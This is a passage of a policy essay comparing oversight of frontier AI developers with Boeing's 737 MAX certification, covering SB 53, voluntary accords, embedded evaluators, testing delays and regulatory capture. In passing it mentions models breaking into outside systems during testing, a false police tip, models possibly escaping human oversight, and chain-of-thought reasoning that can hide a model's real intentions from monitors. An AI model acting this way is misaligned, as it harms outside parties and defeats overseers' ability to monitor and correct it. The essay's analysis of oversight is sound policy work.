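| Protection for employees who speak up | Federal law has covered manufacturers' staff since the end of 2020 | California protects some staff who warn of catastrophic risk |

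California's rules come from SB 53, a 2025 law. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains that the law lets developers design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to verify it. New York and Illinois have adopted similar rules. One aim is to learn enough about the risks to write better laws later.

The law is lenient compared with aviation regulation. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for a violation, about as much as Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and signs of a higher risk of catastrophe, so it probably wouldn't have required Anthropic to report the false police tip. Ziosi argues that California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

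The federal government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

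Boeing's history gives reason to doubt that such layers are enough. The company set up similar ones after the MAX crashes, but they didn't prevent the door-plug blowout.

Boeing also designed the MAX under almost every check in the table. The FAA certified the plane, and Boeing had a legal duty to report defects, decades of experience with the 737, and enough money at stake in lawsuits to make care worthwhile. Only the protection for employees was clearly weaker than it is now. Boeing got around some of these checks, for instance by presenting MCAS as part of an older function, and the FAA didn't notice.

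The checks worked better after the accidents. Independent investigators identified the role of MCAS, and regulators grounded the fleet until Boeing had fixed the system. AI developers are largely free to investigate their own incidents and decide when to put a system back into use. If Boeing had had the same freedom, the MAX might have crashed again.

Approval before release would also come too late for some AI risks. A new airliner can't do much harm to the public until it flies, but AI models have broken into outside systems while developers were still testing them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, finds in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. The institute wants to help develop standards but isn't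 seeking to impose them.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers models released to the public. It also covers models used only inside the company in some cases, where the risk is that a model might escape human oversight.

### Developers as their own inspectors

AI developers have more control over their own safety decisions than Boeing had under delegated certification, because the employees who make those decisions don't act for a regulator. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. By contrast, an authorized representative at Boeing had the FAA's legal authority to withhold an approval, although managers sometimes made that authority hard to use.

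Both industries rely on insiders because insiders know the most. AI testers also have a problem that aircraft inspectors don't, because researchers have shown that the reasoning a model writes out as it works isn't always an accurate account of why it acts as it does. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on this reasoning, called the "chain of thought". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Fortune that the company designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions.

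OpenAI hopes to base its decisions on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI describes them as a long-term goal and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. This is close to Downer's point that reliability depends on slow changes to proven designs. Boeing's assessment of the 787's battery, which rested on an assumption that nobody had tested, shows how a safety case can fail.

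### Evaluators inside the developers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants rules modelled on the FAA. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed in June 2026 that outsiders test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a release. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

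Five months later, Amodei (2026) added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that evaluators should work inside the developers with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. The proposed law would also require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Embedded evaluators would address one of the FAA's worst problems with the MAX, which was that different groups within the agency each had only some of the relevant information. An evaluator who can read internal messages and talk to engineers is much more likely to notice that a modest feature has become a powerful one.

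Boeing's authorized representatives had inside access, and some of them knew about the test pilot's slow response to MCAS, but apparently nobody told the FAA. Embedded evaluators will be an improvement only if they are more independent than those employees were. That depends on who pays them, whether they can report to a regulator or the public without the developer's permission, and who can remove them, since a developer that invites evaluators in voluntarily can also ask them to leave.

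There also have to be enough of them, unlike the FAA's five inspectors for 737 production.

A fixed testing period might do more to counter schedule pressure. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each new version of a powerful model, then wait before using that version for anything except safety tests. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The developer could keep training the model during the wait, so it would have less reason to avoid submitting versions for testing.

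With a fixed testing period, managers couldn't gain time by cutting tests short. But as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder example, time is easier to measure than quality. An auditor can easily count the days but can't easily tell how carefully the developer used them, so a developer could wait out the period with only a few testers.

### Objections to stricter rules

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The economic argument is that the cost of outside testing would burden smaller companies more. If testing cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a rival with sales of $100 million.

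Amodei would apply the rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which would exempt most small companies. This doesn't fully meet the objection, because a challenger would have to cross that threshold to catch up. However, some of the proposals would hurt the leaders most. For example, a 90-day wait that applies only to the most capable models would give everyone else 90 days to close the gap.

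The experts are also a small group who move between AI developers and the bodies that oversee them, as they do in aviation. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report that Ziosi helped write, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. These moves aren't improper, but they make it easier to see how regulatory capture could happen.

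In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely and would rather use existing laws in each industry. Lorica also questions how new rules would work in practice, including whether a law restricting AI that improves itself would cover a programmer who uses an AI tool to speed up training, and who would decide that a model is safe enough. Aviation regulators can answer that kind of question because they have seen decades of crashes. AI regulators would start with much less evidence, and a government could use the power to block a release against a company it dislikes. Amodei acknowledges this danger and wants legal protection against political favouritism.

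### Quick withdrawal, open warnings and the size of the harm

AI developers can withdraw a product more easily than Boeing can. A developer can immediately switch off a model that runs on its own computers, and customers can go back to an older version. OpenAI says it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Such a quick withdrawal costs much less than the 20-month grounding of the MAX, so managers should be more willing to order one.

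A developer loses this advantage if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) or if someone has stolen them. The developer also has to notice the problem. Anthropic could have stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 within minutes in July if it had known what the model was doing.

AI company leaders also speak about danger in a way no Boeing executive did. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Altman has said that OpenAI's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment". This makes it harder for a manager to dismiss an employee's concern as absurd. Amodei argues that openness starts a "race to the top", because recruits choose the more responsible company and its rivals then copy it.

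A company can be candid about risks without being cautious. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Boeing's managers may have taken risks because they didn't see them. Better internal reporting won't solve the problem of an AI developer that understands the danger but carries on because its rivals will do so anyway.

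The worst AI accidents could also do far more harm than the MAX crashes. At $15 million per death, the figure used earlier for those crashes, Anthropic's entire market value on its first day of trading would cover about 117,000 deaths. A pandemic started with a model's help could kill many more people than that, and the company's shares would be worth much less afterwards. The threat of damages would therefore reflect only a small part of the harm from such accidents.
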